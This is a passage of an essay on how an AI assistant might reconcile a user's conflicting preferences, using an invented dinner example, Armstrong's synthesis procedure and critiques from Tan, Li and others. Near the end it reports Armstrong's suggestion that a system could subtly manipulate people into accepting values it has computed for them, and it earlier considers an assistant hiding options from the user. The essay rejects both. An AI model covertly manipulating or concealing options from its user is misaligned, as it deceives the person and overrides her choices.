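Even if Ruth accepts every label the assistant has given her preferences, they will sometimes conflict. Suppose she opens the assistant on a Friday at six to arrange dinner. She is in the mood for her favourite curry restaurant, which costs £30. She also has a lasting wish to save money, and last month she told the assistant to stop nagging her about her budget. It could do four things:

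- book the £30 table without comment
- first show her what she has spent this month, which would persuade her half the time to stay in and cook a £6 curry
- leave restaurants off the list, so that she cooks the £6 curry
- suggest the restaurant's £18 early menu, which would cost her twenty minutes of her evening

The table gives each action an invented score out of ten for each preference. Every £3 saved is worth a point.

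| | Saving money | Eating out | Not being nagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-price table | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spending reminder | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Home curry | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Early menu | 4 | 8 | 8 |

### Putting the higher preference first

If saving has strict priority because it is the broader preference, the assistant picks the home curry. This rule protects long-term aims from exceptions that each look small. The restaurant costs £24 more than cooking, which is a small amount on one Friday but adds up to £1,200 over fifty Fridays. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) similarly models people as having an impulsive self and a long-run self, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

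Taken literally, though, this rule would mean Ruth never eats out again, because cooking is always cheaper. It's also unclear that saving is the higher preference. She saves to avoid worrying about money, but enjoys food for its own sake. Saving affects more of her choices than curry does, but that doesn't make it more important.

Another problem with the rule is that the assistant can save money without nagging Ruth only by hiding the restaurants from her, which works only if she doesn't notice. Strict priority better suits things like her peanut allergy, where she would want no exceptions.

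### Adding up the weights

The assistant could instead multiply each score by a weight and add the results. This takes all three preferences into account and can produce a compromise. Armstrong, whose idea of partial preferences came up earlier, thinks a compromise is nearly always available. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

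If not being nagged always has a weight of 0.2, the totals are:

| Weight on saving | Weight on eating out | Full-price table | Reminder | Home curry | Early menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | **7.0** | 3.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | **6.4** |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | **6.8** | 5.6 |

The reminder always comes last, but any of the other three can come first. Ruth has never stated her weights, and she may not have any that are this exact.

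Weights learned in different domains can also conflict. The early menu would save Ruth £12 but lose her twenty minutes. That is a good trade if she values her time as she does on her £3 walk to the grocer, but not if she values it as she does when she takes a £12 taxi to the concert. A reasonable default is to use the value she places on time in the domain where she would lose it. Here that is an evening out, so the assistant should book the later table unless she has said otherwise.

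Adding also allows enough small advantages to outweigh something that Ruth would never trade, so the rule about peanuts still has to come first.

### Letting meta-preferences decide

Suppose Ruth has also said that she wishes she wanted restaurants less. The assistant could cut the weight on eating out from 0.4 to 0.2 and leave the others at 0.4 and 0.2. The full-price table then scores 4.0, the early menu 4.8 and the home curry 5.2, so she stays in. This rule is attractive because Ruth, rather than the designer, decides which of her desires should count.

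But her wish may be less authentic than the desire it opposes. Perhaps her parents thought restaurants were a waste of money, and she repeats their view out of guilt, while the Friday curry is one of the few things she has chosen for herself. A wish doesn't gain authority just by being about another wish, as the example of the hypnotist showed. Later regret wouldn't settle the matter either, since it might come from the same guilt.

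Armstrong says a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. For example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. People can also endorse a feeling in part. Someone on a fairground ride doesn't want to be crippled by fear, but wouldn't enjoy a ride that felt perfectly safe. The assistant could ask Ruth where her wish came from and how strongly she holds it, then treat the wish as a reason to adjust a weight.

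### Following the present choice

The simplest rule is to book what Ruth picks. She may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that she got a bonus or that a friend is about to move away. The rule also stops the assistant from overruling her for her own good. A quick choice can also be a good one, because automatic responses can work better than deliberate ones in familiar situations.

A choice can be a poor guide to what someone wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags. The pantry records that she eats every bag, so it orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are accurate, but she eats far more Doritos than she wants to.

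They call this an inversion problem. The designer's goal depends on a mental state, but the data record only behaviour, so the system has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. Just as sonar needs physics to turn an echo's return time into a distance, a preference learner needs a theory of how wants lead to choices. More data will improve its predictions of the next choice but, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, won't supply that theory.

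Adding "saving money" as a second objective doesn't solve the problem either. Software that balances several objectives needs a measure of each one, and a log of Ruth's dinners doesn't measure how much she wants to save.

Their main evidence is a 2022 audit of Facebook, which two of them helped carry out. In the United States, the algorithm that orders people's feeds ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race, and in India it did the same with friends of another religion. The pattern held even after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested each user. Users said they valued posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

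Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues infer that the feed had learned people's automatic habits. Users may also have told the auditors what sounded fair, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the two algorithms or the effect of time pressure.

They know of no general method for solving inversion problems but suggest two partial remedies. A system can compare automatic behaviour with more deliberate behaviour, such as what Ruth taps on a Friday evening with what she plans on a Sunday afternoon. Where the two differ, the system should treat its estimate of what she wants as less certain. A company can also survey a small group of users about what they are glad or sorry to have chosen, and apply the results to similar users and products. Search engines already make a similar correction, since people click on the top results partly because they are at the top.

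### Asking the person

Asking Ruth can give the assistant information that isn't in the log, and it leaves the decision to her. But she calls this nagging, and her answer may depend on when she gives it. She might choose the restaurant on Friday and the home curry on Sunday.

Whether the assistant should ask Ruth a question depends on how unsure it is. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that she would later endorse the full-price table. If a wrong booking loses her 10 points, booking without asking has an expected loss of 3 points. A question that annoys her by 2 points is worth asking if her answer is reliable. At 90%, the expected loss is only 1 point, so the assistant should book without asking. It could also ask her once, on a quiet afternoon, for a rule that covers the next three months, which would spread the same 2 points of annoyance over thirteen Fridays.

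If the assistant never asks, Ruth has to influence it through her choices, which takes foresight. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses a model in which a rational part of the user decides whether to engage with something, an impulsive part decides for how long, and an algorithm tries to maximise the total time. Suppose tempting videos hold someone for thirty minutes and useful ones for ten, and she always accepts the useful ones. To make the useful videos the better bet for the algorithm, she has to accept the tempting ones less than a third of the time:

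$$P(\text{accept}) \times 30 < 10$$

Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its goal. Giving users a way to signal disapproval that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can make that horizon much shorter. The proof assumes idealised users and an algorithm that has already learned their strategies, but it suggests a practical feature for Ruth's assistant. A "just this once" button would let her book the restaurant and mark the evening as an exception without the assistant having to say anything.

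### Armstrong's procedure

Armstrong has proposed a way to combine several of these rules. His procedure turns one person's preferences at roughly one moment into a single utility function, in five steps:

1. Collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, and record how strongly the person holds each one.
2. Sort them into preferences about the world, preferences about the person's own identity, meta-preferences, and preferences about how to carry out the procedure.
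3. Use machine learning to group similar preferences and extend them to new situations, then put their weights on a common scale. Preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations get less weight.
4. Let the meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them.
5. Combine everything into one function.

He wants a utility function because it is easier to apply in new situations than a list of preferences and less likely to change as an AI system modifies itself.

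In his toy model, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. Its preference for a red cube in the correct bin over one in the wrong bin has a weight of 20. Its preferences for the correct bin over the floor, and for the floor over the wrong bin, each have a weight of 12. These weights are slightly inconsistent, because the two smaller ones add up to 24, not 20.

To reconcile them, let the floor be worth 0, the correct bin v and the wrong bin −v. Armstrong's result matches the value of v that minimises the squared errors, with each error multiplied by the weight of the preference:

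$$20(2v - 20)^2 + 2 \times 12(v - 12)^2$$

This gives a v of 10.46. The robot's weights for eggs are lower, at 17, 9 and 9, so v is 8.60.

The robot then applies two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is for treating cubes and eggs alike. It lowers the weights for cubes to 19, 11 and 11 and raises those for eggs to 18, 10 and 10. Repeating the calculation gives about 9.8 for cubes and 9.2 for eggs, so the two are closer but not equal. The second, with a weight of 2, is against preferences unrelated to bins. The robot has two of these, about objects on the conveyor belt, with weights of 2 and 1, so this meta-preference removes both.

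Preferences about identity need to be combined differently. Armstrong adds a second robot and supposes that the first wants to achieve at least as much as the second. He represents this with a smoothed version of the minimum. If Ruth wants to be both a good sister and a good colleague, scores of 10 and 0 in the two roles have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their minimum is 0 instead of 5. The minimum therefore better represents someone who won't give up one role for the other.

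The toy model also shows how the procedure can create a preference. Before the meta-preferences apply, the robot prefers an egg near the start of the belt to one near the end, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. To put both on one scale, the procedure gives the two groups the same average. An egg at the start of the belt then scores +2, higher than an egg on the floor, although the robot never made that comparison. Armstrong calls these values odd, and in his example a meta-preference happens to remove them.

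### Objections to the procedure

Readers on the forum LessWrong and its sister site raised several objections to Armstrong's proposal. One doubted that machine learning could extend a preference such as valuing happy experiences to every possible situation, because nobody can tell which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this and assigned the problem to an earlier stage, in which the system works out what the person's concepts refer to.

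Another critic thought the design had too many hand-chosen parts, and that large models trained on a lot of data might do better, as they had in image recognition. He was especially worried about the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. He thought adding more levels of such reasoning made the system harder to trust. This seems right for sweeping principles. If Ruth once said she should always be consistent, a system that applied this literally might take away her Friday curry.

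A third reader feared that the procedure would lock in people's mistakes. If some moral views are true, a person with bad meta-preferences could end up permanently committed to false ones. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences than to the meta-preferences. He also said he was aiming for an adequate result, because he doesn't think an optimal one exists. Shifting the weight this way protects people from principles they hold confidently but out of ignorance, but the designer has to decide which principles those are.

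The most awkward problem, which Armstrong raised himself, is that people tend to reject values that someone else has worked out for them, so they are likely to say no when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggested involving people in working out their values, and also that the system might subtly manipulate them towards accepting the result if it seemed safe. A reader asked why people shouldn't be free to change the result, and warned that they would lose trust if they discovered the manipulation. I think the reader was right. Ruth's wish not to be nagged is a mild form of the same resistance, and a system that secretly overcame it would be ignoring one of the preferences it was meant to combine.

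### Is satisfying preferences the right aim?

All these rules assume that the assistant should satisfy Ruth's preferences once it has put them in order. Tan and colleagues think this is the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant. Like Thoma, they see a preference as the result of someone's reasons and values, and they object that it leaves out most of these.

Words such as "healthy", "honest" and "funny" both describe an option and evaluate it, whereas "better" says very little about it. Philosophers call these descriptive and evaluative words thick concepts. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) points out that calling something unkind gives a reason for thinking it bad. If the assistant stores only that Ruth prefers the restaurant by a certain number of points, it has little basis for suggesting an alternative when the restaurant closes. If it knows that she goes there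 to keep up with an old friend, it can suggest inviting the friend to dinner.

Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each concept separately, so on Friday thrift favours the home curry and pleasure favours the restaurant. She then weighs these judgements against each other in a way that suits the occasion, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses an option.

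Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures them both. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose Ruth could save £300 a month by moving to a cheaper town, but would live far from her sister, and she can't say which option is better. If the two were exactly equal to her, saving another £10 a month would make her move. If she still can't say which is better, they weren't equal, and any score the assistant gave them would be wrong. There is experimental evidence that people's preferences have gaps. Li describes two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit the standard models of rational preference.

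Tan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people readily trade cost against quality there. Friday's dinner is probably such a task. For an assistant that helps with everything, they propose that it follow the norms of its role. They think a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, helps her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests. It also considers other people. Li gives a similar example from hospitals, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences would hide this difference.

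Chatbot training already works partly like this, according to Tan and colleagues. The people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would like for themselves.

Defenders of utility functions reply that gaps in their preferences make people easy to exploit. Suppose Ruth can't rank a concert against a weekend with her sister, even if someone adds £10 to the weekend. She might swap the weekend plus £10 for the concert, then swap the concert for the weekend alone, and end up £10 worse off. Tan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Thornley and Petersen: a person should never accept something worse than an option they have already turned down. Ruth would then refuse the second swap without needing a complete ranking, though she would have to remember what she gave up.

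A more practical reply is that the assistant has to do something on Friday, even if Ruth's values have no common scale. The norms of a good assistant don't settle what it should do, because they conflict in the same way. Respecting her freedom to choose favours the full-price table, while respecting her deeper values favours the home curry. Someone also has to decide what the norms are. Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on them, but Li warns that this could make inequality worse, because some communities are much better equipped than others to take part.

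Role norms seem most useful to me as limits on how the assistant may act. They forbid it to hide the restaurants and require it to let Ruth decide whether to move. Within those limits, it still has to weight the preferences or ask a question to choose a dinner.

Categories would therefore still be useful, though not mainly as terms to add together. An assistant that follows role norms has to learn what each user cares about, and named values such as thrift and friendship would record the user's reasons in a form she can correct. Domains would mark where she accepts trade-offs. For groceries, the assistant could use a price for her time and shop without asking her. A decision about her sister would go in a category with no price, so the assistant would explain what each option involves and wait for her answer.
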